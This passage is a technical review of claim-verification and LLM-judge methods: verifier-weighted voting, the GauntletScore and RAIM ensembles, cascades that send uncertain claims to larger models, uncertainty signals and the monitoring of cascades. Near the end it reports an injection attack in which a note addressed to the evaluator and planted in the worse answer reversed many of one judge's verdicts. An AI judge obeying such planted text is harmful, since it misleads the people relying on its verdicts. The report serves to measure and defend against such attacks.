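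All these figures need some caution. In a separate table that adds components one at a time, four successive additions raise accuracy on FEVER by 1.69, 1.69, 1.69 and 1.70 points, and on VitaminC, another claim collection, by 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99. Real measurements would hardly be so regular. The full system's accuracy on VitaminC is 99.78% in one place and 97.51% in another, and the developers say some appendix tables contain placeholder values. The gain from entailment selection is plausible but needs independent replication.

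### Majority voting and a verifier in mathematics

The best evidence for combining votes with a discriminative score comes from mathematics. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, a 32-billion-parameter model writes many solutions to each problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier gives each solution a score. Suppose six solutions end in three different answers:

| Final answer | Verifier's scores | Votes | Total score |
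|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 72 | 0.9, 0.8 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

A majority vote picks 70. Choosing the solution with the highest score picks 15, which may be a single mistake by the verifier. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks 72, the only answer with both several votes and high scores. Another rule uses the average score minus a penalty for rare answers:

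value of an answer = average score − α × ln(number of solutions) ÷ (votes for the answer + 1)

With α at 0.5, the values are 0.18 for 70, 0.55 for 72 and 0.50 for 15, so this rule picks 72 too.

With 32 solutions per problem, the methods had the following accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 51.9% | 56.9% |
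| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest verifier score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME, the verifier alone is almost six points worse than a simple vote, but adding it to the vote gains 2.5 points. Writing 32 solutions took 24 minutes, and the verifier scored them in 1.66 seconds. A generative verifier that checks each solution twice takes another 57 minutes.

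On AIME 2025, the discriminative hybrid beat generative verification by 15.3 points when both had 13.8 minutes per problem. According to the paper's timings, that is only enough time for the generative system to write one solution and check it twice, so it has no other solutions to choose from, while the discriminative system can write and score 16. At 15.7 minutes, the generative system has four solutions and the lead falls to 2.8 points. Beyond 22.5 minutes, generative verification wins.

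The argument about compute also applies to checking facts when a system writes several answers and has to choose one. A discriminative score takes so little compute that nearly all the rest can go into producing better candidates. The protection against a single inflated score applies here too, and R2VC's gain of 2.2 points over a majority vote is close to the gain on AIME.

The size of the lead in mathematics does not carry over to fact checking. A checker usually receives a finished claim, so it cannot save compute on long solutions and use it for more candidates. Majority voting is also less trustworthy for facts. Wrong calculations tend to produce many different numbers, while a model that has learned a false birthplace will repeat it in every sample, so the majority answer will be wrong. A small verifier without evidence would also have little basis for judging a factual claim, because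 the claim, unlike a mathematical solution, does not contain most of the information needed to judge it.

### GauntletScore

GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson described in November 2026, combines three unnamed commercial models. Readers A and B are decision models, and Reader C is a general-purpose frontier model.

1. A fast model identifies what kind of claim it has received and what needs checking.
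2. The engine breaks the claim into parts and puts each part to the readers as a question with fixed answers.
3. It stores every answer with its source and strength.
4. A fixed Bayesian rule combines the answers. The claim as a whole holds only if its parts hold.
5. If readers disagree, a weighted vote decides. Two final rules can still reject a claim, for example because its numbers don't match the source.

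The Bayesian rule starts at even odds, which means a 50% probability, and multiplies:

odds that a part is supported = 1 × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × …

Each ratio is how much more likely a reader's answer is if the part is supported than if it isn't. Starting from even odds, illustrative ratios of 6 and 4 give odds of 24 to 1, or 96%. The rule limits how far a single answer can move the odds, and it counts evidence with a shared origin only once. If both answers relied on evidence with the same origin and only the ratio of 6 counted, the odds would be 6 to 1, or 86%. This is a simple protection against correlated errors, though it can't detect a blind spot that two models share.

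The engine counts evidence against a claim only when two readers agree on it. On the benchmark, however, a claim passes only if its verdict is "confirmed", the highest of several levels, so the engine is stricter overall than either decision model.

On the full LLM-AggreFact test set, the engine scored 79.51%, level with the best single model on the leaderboard. It beat Reader A by 1.66 points (95% interval 0.80 to 2.53) and Reader B by 2.17 (1.29 to 3.06). Reader C judged only a sample of 2,992 claims on its own, which gives the most useful comparison:

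| System | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 80.00% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Reader C | 79.63% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| Reader A | 78.67% | 67.8% | 89.5% |
| Reader B | 77.81% | 66.6% | 89.0% |

The combination leads Reader C, its strongest member, by 0.37 points, with an interval from −0.66 to 1.37, so it may be no better than Reader C alone. It wrongly rejects fewer sound claims than Reader C but misses more unsupported ones.

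It doesn't save much either. Readers A and B settled a claim without Reader C only when both confidently found it supported, which happened for 5,911 of the 29,320 claims. They were right on 98.7% of these. The other 80% still needed the expensive model as well as two readings by the decision models. Hobbs and Hinson chose this configuration for accuracy and don't publish its cost.

The engine clearly beat the decision models, but its 1.66-point lead may not come entirely from combining models. It caught more unsupported claims than Reader A on all eleven datasets and kept fewer supported ones on ten. A higher threshold would have shifted Reader A's results in the same direction. Hobbs and Hinson chose the engine's rules on the benchmark's development data but scored each decision model at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Tuning Reader A's threshold on the same data would show how much of the lead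 comes from combining models.

### Where GauntletScore gains and loses

Half of the lead over Reader A comes from one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, where several-sentence summaries accompany full news articles.

| Dataset | GauntletScore | Reader A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 76.45% | 67.12% | +9.33 |
| LFQA | 89.33% | 84.87% | +4.46 |
| ClaimVerify | 77.52% | 73.54% | +3.98 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 74.95% | 75.79% | −0.84 |
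| WiCE | 81.94% | 85.84% | −3.90 |

The engine caught 33 of the 57 faulty news summaries, and Reader A caught 21. Of the 15 summaries that only the engine judged correctly, eight contained a single wrong detail that it found by reading one sentence at a time. Splitting the summaries into sentences may therefore have helped as much as combining the models. Reader C alone also did well on these articles, scoring 75.0% on the sampled summaries against the engine's 77.1%.

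Without AggreFact-CNN, the engine's lead over Reader A falls to 0.90 points, though the interval stays above zero. The lead generally grows with document length, from 0.8 points for documents under 200 words to 2.7 for those of 800 words or more. This fits the earlier finding that splitting helps most when a long text contains one wrong detail.

The same strictness is a disadvantage on WiCE, where the engine kept 71% of the supported Wikipedia statements and Reader A kept 88%. In a sample of 30 errors, the engine mostly rejected fair paraphrases or failed to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. In nine of 16 wrong rejections, both decision models had judged the whole claim correctly. AI agents reviewed these errors and no person checked them, but the pattern agrees with Hu and colleagues' result that splitting lowers a strong verifier's score on WiCE.

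Hobbs and Hinson founded Genstrata, the company that sells GauntletScore, and own shares in it. They took unusual care with the test. They froze the engine beforehand, committed to a stopping plan and ran the test set only once. They also published the verdict on every claim, so anyone can recompute the score. But they keep the prompts, rules and names of the readers secret, so outsiders can't rerun the system or test a simpler combination of the same models.

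Its other advantage is that it keeps a record for each verdict, so a reviewer can see which part of a claim failed and which reader objected. This record may justify the extra calls in regulated work, where someone has to defend the decision. Hobbs and Hinson didn't test whether the records help reviewers find errors faster or more reliably.

### A panel of ten small judges

Onofri and Di Pietro's RAIM, from September 2026, aims for low cost instead. According to Hobbs and Hinson, ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judge each claim, and a logistic regression combines their outputs. A linear probe does the same calculation on hidden states. The regression can give a weight near zero to a judge that is poor or merely repeats another, which avoids the main weakness of equal votes. However, it needs labelled claims, and weights learned on one kind of text may not suit another. Onofri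 and Di Pietro use cross-fitting to test the weights. RAIM also uses the judges' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member, which would have been useful in several of the combinations above.

Across eight benchmarks, the panel's balanced accuracy was about 2.9 points lower than a frontier judge's, but the panel cost about 1/64 as much. That makes it a good choice for screening large volumes of text that might otherwise go unchecked.

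A single decision model is the stronger competitor to a combination of small judges. In GauntletScore's sample, Reader A alone was only about one point behind the frontier model. On conflicts with a supplied source, Liu and colleagues found that Perplexity's Decider equalled GPT-6 Sol for less than 1% of the cost, compared with about 1.6% (1/64) for the small judges. The benchmarks and frontier judges differ, so we can't tell from these figures whether one decision model is better than ten small judges, but a buyer should try a good one first.

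## Sending uncertain claims to a larger model

GauntletScore needed its expensive third reader for four claims out of five. A cascade is meant to save more by using a smaller verifier for the claims it scores with high confidence and a larger model only for the rest. In several tests from 2026, cascades matched or nearly matched the larger model's accuracy while sending it between a sixth and three quarters of the cases. It is less clear whether cascades improve on a good smaller verifier alone, or whether the verifier's confidence is a reliable guide to which claims need the larger model.

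### The cascade as an algorithm

A cascade needs a larger model, a threshold *t* between 0.5 and 1, and a verifier that returns a probability *p* that the claim is supported.

1. The verifier scores the claim against the evidence.
2. The system computes the verifier's confidence, max(*p*, 1 − *p*).
3. If the confidence is at least *t*, the verifier's verdict stands.
4. Otherwise the larger model receives the same claim and evidence, and its verdict is final.

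With *t* at 0.8, a claim that scores 0.93 passes. A claim that scores 0.12 fails without going to the larger model, because the confidence is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. A claim that scores 0.65 goes to the larger model, because the confidence is only 0.65.

Every claim pays for the verifier, and some also pay for the larger model:

cost per claim = verifier's cost + share escalated × larger model's cost

The effect on accuracy depends only on the claims that the verifier keeps. If both models would have given the same verdict on a kept claim, the cascade loses nothing by skipping the larger one. The difference comes from the others:

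cascade's accuracy − larger model's accuracy = (A − B) ÷ all claims

Here A is the number of kept claims that only the verifier gets right, and B is the number that only the larger model gets right. To beat the larger model, the verifier must therefore be confident and right on some claims that the larger model gets wrong.

### Doubtful claims and doubtful verdicts

A score can separate supported from unsupported claims well and still be useless for choosing which claims to send to a larger model. Suppose a verifier checks 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims and returns only 0.95 or 0.05. It gives 0.95 to 90 of the supported claims and 10 of the unsupported ones, and 0.05 to the rest. Its AUROC for separating the claims is 0.90. But its confidence in its verdict is 0.95 on all 200 claims, including the 20 it gets wrong, so its AUROC for separating correct verdicts from errors is 0.50,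 and any confidence threshold sends either all the claims to the larger model or none of them.

Routing works only if the verifier is less confident when it is wrong. Jev's AUROC of 0.722 on this second test is better than chance, but Jev still makes many errors with high confidence.

A cascade can miss errors that Jev makes with high confidence. Jev was wrong on 29% of the claims it scored around 0.05. Those scores correspond to a confidence of 0.95, so nearly any threshold would accept the verdicts without sending the claims to a larger model. Do Rosario and Atef also counted ten claims on which Jev reported complete certainty and was wrong.

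The larger model often can't provide the scores needed for routing. OpenAI's API doesn't return word probabilities for GPT-6 Astra, so a system that started with Astra would have no comparable score for deciding when to send a claim to another model. With this pair, the smaller model therefore has to run first.

### Jev and GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims

Do Rosario and Atef gave both models 495 claims, 45 from each of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Of these claims, 297 were supported and 198 were unsupported. They then simulated the cascade using the stored answers. The table shows the results, with balanced accuracy averaged over the datasets. "Low" and "high" are settings for how much Astra may reason internally.

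| Set-up | Balanced accuracy | False-verification rate | Sent to Astra | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.27% | 23.2% | None | $0.05 |
| Cascade | 74.10% | 19.2% | 29.9% | $2.92 |
| Astra alone, low | 73.83% | 14.1% | All | $8.93 |
| Astra alone, high | 74.11% | 13.1% | All | $10.70 |
| Perfect routing | 82.91% | 12.1% | 20.2% | $1.60 |

Astra costs 187 times as much as Jev and scores 0.56 points higher in balanced accuracy, with a 95% interval from 4.5 points in Jev's favor to 5.6 points in Astra's. There is much stronger evidence that Astra verifies fewer unsupported claims, since it passed 28 of the 198 while Jev passed 46.

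The cascade costs about a third as much as Astra alone. It costs slightly more than the $2.72 that the formula predicts from average prices, so the claims with uncertain Jev scores must cost more than average to process with Astra.

Whether two models can complement each other depends on where each one fails:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both right | 354 |
| Only Jev right | 41 |
| Only Astra right | 34 |
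| Both wrong | 66 |

Of 495 claims, Jev got 100 wrong and Astra 107. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 100 × 107 ÷ 495 = 21.6 claims. Both were actually wrong on 66, about three times as many. Exactly one model was wrong on another 75 claims, and the choice of model matters only for these. An ideal router would keep Jev's answer on the 41 that only Astra got wrong and send Astra the 34 that only Jev got wrong.

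Most of those 75 disagreements arise because Astra is stricter than Jev. Jev passed 289 claims and Astra only 246, so in 59 of the 75 cases Jev passed the claim and Astra flagged it, and in the other 16 the reverse happened. Raising Jev's pass mark might make it behave much more like Astra at no extra cost. This is the obvious alternative to the cascade, but the comparison didn't adjust Jev's pass mark.

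### Random escalation

The cascade's accuracy is less impressive for its price when compared with escalating claims at random. Do Rosario and Atef escalated 30.9% of the claims at random and got 73.36% accuracy for $2.81 per thousand claims. They couldn't distinguish this accuracy from that of Astra alone either. Choosing claims by confidence was more accurate than choosing at random at all six escalation shares they tried, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but only one of the six results lay outside the range that random choice produced.

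This control was bound to do well, because a random mixture of two checkers scores, on average, the weighted mean of their scores. When the checkers are almost tied, every mixture scores about the same as either one. Judged on accuracy, the saving over Astra is no reason to build a cascade, since using Jev alone saves more. The cascade costs 61 times as much as Jev and scores 0.83 points higher, with an interval from −3.36 to 4.86 for the difference.

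The argument for the cascade has to rest on the false-verification rate, where the two models do differ. By the same arithmetic, escalating a random 30.9% of claims would lower that rate from 23.2% to about 20.4%. Escalating a similar share by confidence lowered it to 19.2%, a difference of two or three claims. The gap is wider at 64.8% escalation, where random choice would give about 17.3% and confidence gave 13.6%. At that setting the cascade accepted 27 unsupported claims, compared with 28 for Astra alone, and cost $6.43 per thousand claims instead of $8.93.

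If false approvals are the main concern, a product could use a simpler rule that ignores confidence, accepts all of Jev's rejections, and sends every claim Jev passes to Astra. The published counts imply that both models would approve only 24 of the 198 unsupported claims (12.1%), at a cost of roughly $5.30 per thousand claims. However, only 69% of the supported claims would pass, compared with 73% for Astra alone and 82% for Jev alone.

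Leaving doubtful claims unmarked costs less than sending them to a larger model. When Jev answered only the 48.7% of claims it was most confident about, it accepted 7.2% of the unsupported ones among them. When it answered only the top 35.2%, that rate fell to 2.1%. This approach suits a product that shows a green check beside verified sentences and nothing beside the others.

### Perfect routing and cross-fitting

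Perfect routing escalates only the 100 claims that Jev gets wrong. Its accuracy of 82.9% is the highest any router could reach with this pair, and the real cascade achieved less than a tenth of the possible improvement over Jev. Even perfect routing wastes money by this definition, because Astra also gets 66 of the 100 claims wrong. Escalating only the other 34 would give the same accuracy with about a third of the calls. A router trained to predict whether the larger model will correct an error could in principle learn to escalate only such claims, but a verifier's confidence contains no information about the larger model.

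Cross-fitting guards against a different source of misleading results by testing a threshold only on claims that were not used to choose it. Do Rosario and Atef repeated it with 200 random divisions of the claims into five parts. This lowered the cascade's score by 1.72 points and raised its cost from $1.62 to $2.92 per thousand claims. The paper corrects the more favorable results, which the first author had already published in an article.

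The repeats also show that 495 claims are too few to choose a threshold reliably. Of the 1,000 thresholds chosen, 669 were 0.80, which escalates 17.2% of claims, and 253 were the strictest available, which escalates 64.8%. The reported escalation rate of 29.9% is an average over all 1,000 choices, and no single threshold produces it.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The sample is the main weakness. RAGTruth contributes only four unsupported claims, so changing the verdict on one of them moves the overall score by more than the gap between the two models. An earlier run of Jev on the same claims differed in seven verdicts and scored 0.8 points lower. A small correction to Astra's prompt raised its score from 73.06% to 73.83%, which put it ahead.

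Another limit is that Astra's prompt banned written reasoning. Raising the effort setting added only 0.3 points, but the median answer still used only 21 hidden reasoning tokens. Duan and colleagues found that reasoning barely helped generative models on questions about supplied documents. The ban may therefore matter little for this task, but nobody has tested that on these claims.

Both models have successors, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and TypeSafe's Jev 1.14, so the exact figures are already out of date. Do Rosario and Atef work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells claim verification. They published every prediction and prompt. They also report that their copy of MiniCheck-FT5 scored 61.6%, far below its published 75.0% on the test portion, so they left it out and don't vouch for the rest of their test software.

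### Rubric judges that fail together

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* is more pessimistic about the same kind of pairing. It compares Jev and Perplexity's Decider with lower-priced language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgements from nine collections. A typical judgement is a grade on one criterion for a learner's essay, a dialogue reply or a chatbot's health advice. Seven collections use ordered grades, and the other two use yes-or-no criteria.

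The most damaging test uses Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven graded collections. Three language models judged these 84 items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. The paper estimates that 50.3% would do so by chance, based on how often each model gives that answer on other items with the same criterion and the same correct grade. For the Decider's confident errors, 86.5% of verdicts repeated the wrong answer, compared with 47.9% expected by chance.

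A cascade never sends such verdicts to the larger model, and here the larger model would not have corrected them. With cross-fitted thresholds, the best cascade that started with Jev beat the best single judge by 1.5 points, but on six of the nine collections the cascade did worse, by up to 7.3 points. Even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that used the lower-priced models as the fallback never gained more than 2.7 points. Using the same makers' higher-priced models instead didn't help much. The best of those cascades beat the strongest single judge at either price by 1.7 points.

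Cascades that started with the Decider disappointed for another reason. On the learner essays, one of them beat its fallback by 17.4 points because the Decider was right in many places where the language model was wrong. But the Decider was so much better than the language model on these essays that, at its best setting, it beat the cascade on its own. Sending claims to a second model that makes different errors doesn't help if that model is weaker on those claims.

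The cascades clearly succeeded only in reducing cost. On seven of the nine collections, a cascade that started with Jev matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

### Do the two studies disagree?

One paper stresses that the two kinds of model make different errors and the other that they make the same ones, partly because the tasks differ. When checking a claim, both models can read the passage that does or doesn't support it, but a grade depends partly on conventions that may not appear in the written criteria. Human raters gave one of the top two grades in 36.3% of the essay judgements, while Jev and the language models each did so in at most 4.2%. If all the models are given the same incomplete instructions and no information about how generous the raters were, they will make the same mistake.

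Some of those mistakes may be due to wrong labels. Among items graded by several people, the graders had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. When two very different models both contradict an uncertain label, the label may be wrong. This could explain some of the 66 claims on which both Jev and Astra were marked wrong.

The result also depends on which errors are counted. The 96.0% comes from the most confident errors, while the 41 and 34 come from all 495 claims. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* finds that, across all of Jev's errors, repeats exceed the chance rate by 19 to 34 points on six collections and by 9 on the essays. On the claims from LLM-AggreFact, Astra repeated 66 of Jev's 100 errors. About 22 would be expected if the two models' errors were independent, so the excess is 44 points. The comparison is rough because a yes-or-no task has only one possible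 wrong answer, but it doesn't support the idea that models make more independent errors when they check claims.

The cascades' results conflict even less. The claim-checking cascade beat Astra by 0.27 points, well within the range found for rubrics. On the two yes-or-no collections, which most resemble claim checking, the cascade gained 1.5 points on one and lost 1.0 on the other. The task therefore explains much of the 96.0%, but both studies lead to the same practical conclusion that a cascade costs less than the larger model and adds little or no accuracy.

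### When the larger model is clearly better

A cascade helps more when the larger model is clearly better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested Jev and GPT-6 Astra mostly on preference pairs, where the judge picks the better of two answers. Jev did nearly as well as Astra when the verdict could be read directly from the text, and was within about two points of it on factual answers with evidence supplied. Jev was 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the answer.

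Jev's confidence helped distinguish these cases. On the 3,744 items where it was at least 0.9, Jev scored 94.7% and Astra 94.4%. The cascade could therefore keep Jev's verdicts on these items with almost no loss and send only the others to Astra.

In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran Jev 1.14 and a newer version of the Decider before Claude Opus 5.5, which was allowed to reason. The table shows these results alongside those from the test on claims. All thresholds came from data other than the test cases.

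| Test | Source | Fallback | Escalated | Cascade minus fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with evidence | Do Rosario and Atef | GPT-6 Astra | 30% | +0.3 points |
| 1,610 preference pairs | Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 31% | +0.9 points |
| 570 pairs from new sources | Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 74% | 0 |
| LLMBar | Subramanian | Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% | 0 |
| JudgeBench | Subramanian | Claude Opus 5.5 | 60% | −2.1 points |

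The worse the cheap model is at the task, the more cases it has to escalate. On the 570 new pairs, Jev alone was 14 points behind Astra. The cascade closed the gap but saved only a quarter of the cost. On JudgeBench, where questions require difficult reasoning, the cascade had to escalate most cases and still fell short.

The larger model's lead depends heavily on whether it is allowed to reason. On JudgeBench, Jev 1.14 scored 82.3%, while GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it. A fallback that doesn't reason would add little there. This is another reason to be careful with the near-tie between Jev and Astra on claims, since Astra's instructions discouraged reasoning.

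Li and colleagues also propose a way to avoid thresholds that look good by luck. They accept a threshold only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the cascade's accuracy, rather than the measured accuracy itself, is close enough to the larger model's accuracy. With about 100 labelled examples, this reduced the chance of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. The safer thresholds send more cases to the larger model, which reduces the saving.

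When a question has many candidate answers, the larger model can instead write one reference answer, and the cheap model can compare each candidate with it. Subramanian found that a reference by GPT-5.6 raised Jev's accuracy on JudgeBench from 82.3% to 91.4%. With 16 candidates, this cost about half a cent per question, compared with eight cents for having GPT-5.6 judge all 16 with reasoning. But a reference suits only questions with a definite answer. On RewardBench 2, which mixes many kinds of request, it lowered Jev's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%.

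### Other ways to measure doubt

Escalation needs some measure of doubt, such as a decision model's probability or the inconsistency among a language model's answers to the same question. Xue and colleagues used the second measure in 2025. In their system, a language model answers a question ten times, and an entailment model measures how well the answers agree. If they agree closely, the system accepts the original answer, and if they conflict badly, it flags the answer as a hallucination. It sends the question to a second language model only when agreement falls in between, and then compares the two models' answers.

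Calling a 70-billion-parameter second model on every question raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. When the system used self-disagreement to choose which questions to send, it got 70% of that improvement by sending 40% to 49% of them, but it had to send 72% to 86.5% to get 95%. Sending randomly chosen questions would have required roughly 70% of the calls to get 70% of the improvement, so self-disagreement was a useful signal, though not a very precise one.

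Wang, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency*, published in January, combine two signals and escalate to a search engine instead of a larger model. The first signal is certainty, based on the probabilities of the words for "true" and "false":

certainty = |P(true) − P(false)|

If the two most probable words mean the same verdict, the system sets certainty to 1. This exception can overstate certainty. Suppose "True" has a probability of 0.31, "true" 0.30, "False" 0.29 and "false" 0.10. The total is 0.61 for true and 0.39 for false, a difference of only 0.22, but the system sets certainty to 1 because the two most probable words agree.

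The second signal tests whether the model's explanations hold up under pressure. The model explains the claim several times on the assumption that it is true and several times on the assumption that it is false. An entailment model then compares every explanation in one group with every explanation in the other, in both directions:

consistency = 1 − average probability of contradiction

For the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a knowledgeable model will name Canberra under both assumptions, so the explanations agree. A model that doesn't know will defend whatever it was told to assume. The two signals determine what happens next:

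| | Explanations agree | Explanations conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Model is certain | Answers from memory | Searches for the point in dispute |
| Model is uncertain | Names what it doesn't know and searches for it | Searches in several rounds |

With GPT-4o, F1 on false claims was 0.62 on SciFact and 0.76 on HOVER, compared with 0.58 and 0.66 for FIRE, an earlier system that searches when the model's stated confidence is low. With GPT-4o-mini, however, FIRE was slightly ahead on SciFact's false claims (0.57 to 0.55). The combined signal was better calibrated than stated confidence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on SciFact, its expected calibration error was 0.129, against 0.235 for stated confidence.

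The evidence for choosing a different kind of search in each case is weaker. When the model was certain but inconsistent, a targeted search beat a long general one on all three datasets, by 2 to 12 points of macro-F1. Wang and colleagues write that the general search works better when the model is uncertain but consistent, but their figures show this on only one of the three datasets. The router also adds computation, because it needs several written explanations for every claim, including those the model answers from memory.

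*Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) uses a discriminative verifier to decide when to search the web. A language model splits a scientific claim into short facts, and a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model scores each one against the supplied document. Facts scoring 0.80 or above count as supported, and those scoring 0.25 or below count as refuted. The system searches the web only for facts that score in between, using sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, and MiniCheck scores those facts again with the new evidence. A language model then uses the results to judge the whole claim.

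On 300 biomedical claims, the full system reached an F1 of 66.7%, compared with 62.0% without the search and 60.7% for MiniCheck alone. But the lower limit is questionable, because a low MiniCheck score means that the document doesn't support a fact, not that it contradicts it. If a document omits a fact, the score may well be below 0.25, and the system will label the fact refuted without searching. In the stadium example, the passage without the renovation might score 0.12, so the system would never search for the missing capacity. A verifier that separates "contradicted" from "not mentioned" would be a better trigger for search.

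### Deciding when another judge is worth calling

A panel of several judges raises a broader version of the same question. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, published in August, learn the answer from a small set of labelled examples. They build the panel one judge at a time. For each candidate, they measure how much its verdicts would reduce the panel's squared error (the Brier score) on examples that weren't used to fit the panel. They add the best candidate only if

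reduction in error − λ × cost of the judge > τ

Here λ converts cost into error, and τ is the smallest gain that justifies adding a judge, usually 0.005. If no candidate's gain reaches τ, the panel is complete. The procedure then runs again within declared groups of examples, such as adversarial ones, so a judge that doesn't help on average can still be added for a group where it does. The procedure chooses which judges to call for each kind of example, whereas a cascade decides separately for each claim.

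The table gives the squared error, with the average compute in brackets, where one call to a language model counts as 1. The confidence cascade calls the judges in a fixed order until the result is certain enough.

| Benchmark | Learned stopping | Confidence cascade | Best use of all judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (preferences) | 0.188 (3.5) | 0.211 (2.5) | 0.180 (7) |
| JailbreakBench (safety) | 0.109 (2.3) | 0.121 (1.4) | 0.107 (7) |
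| RewardBench (preferences) | 0.029 (1.8) | 0.031 (1.0) | 0.020 (7) |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.068 (1.7) | 0.066 (1.7) | 0.054 (5) |

Learned stopping works best on LLMBar and JailbreakBench, where it comes close to the full panel for half the cost or less. On those two benchmarks, it has lower error than the cascade but makes more calls. On MATH-500, the two methods cost the same and the cascade is slightly better. Calling the full panel reduces error considerably on RewardBench and MATH-500.

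The rule protects well against redundant judges. When Zhu and colleagues added four exact copies of one judge to the LLMBar pool, the learned panel didn't change, but the error of a jury that weights judges by estimated reliability rose from 0.206 to 0.286 because the copies outvoted the other judges.

The threshold τ is hard to set. Raising it to 0.020 reduced the number of calls on every benchmark listed for that test, but error rose from 0.214 to 0.232 on hard reasoning problems and fell from 0.188 to 0.183 on LLMBar. Choosing τ from such results would repeat the mistake that cross-fitting corrects. None of these benchmarks involves checking claims against evidence. The closest is a set of summaries graded for quality, on which the rule stopped after a single judge.

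### Monitoring a cascade

A cascade's records can't show how many confident errors it accepts, because nobody rechecks those claims. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured this problem in mathematics, where an answer key reveals every error. In their cascade, a small model answers each question, a verifier accepts or rejects the answer, and a larger model replaces the rejected ones. The paper uses a different name for the false-verification rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

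With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the rate was 12% for answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% for answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are harder to spot. Operators who upgrade the model that writes the answers may therefore need to upgrade the verifier too.

Stronger verifiers reduced the rate on harder problems from 42% to between 5% and 9%. But one of them, GPT-4.1, rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must also have rejected about 15% of the correct ones. Each rejection requires a call to the larger model, so most of the saving that justified the cascade was lost.

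Rajput and colleagues then retrained the small model on the larger model's corrections, hoping it would need fewer corrections, but it got worse. The true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%, while the verifier's estimate stayed near 3%. This was a single training run, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. A claim-checking cascade can avoid the same problem if people regularly label a random sample of the verdicts it accepted with high confidence.

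Such a sample may still miss deliberate attacks. Subramanian inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the worse of two answers. This reversed 23.3% of Jev's correct verdicts, but only 4.7% of the Decider's and 0.4% of Claude Opus 5.5's. A robust fallback doesn't help if the first model is so confident in its manipulated verdict that it doesn't pass the claim on, and Subramanian doesn't report how confident the reversed verdicts were. Anyone checking text from untrusted writers should measure that confidence before choosing the first model in a cascade.
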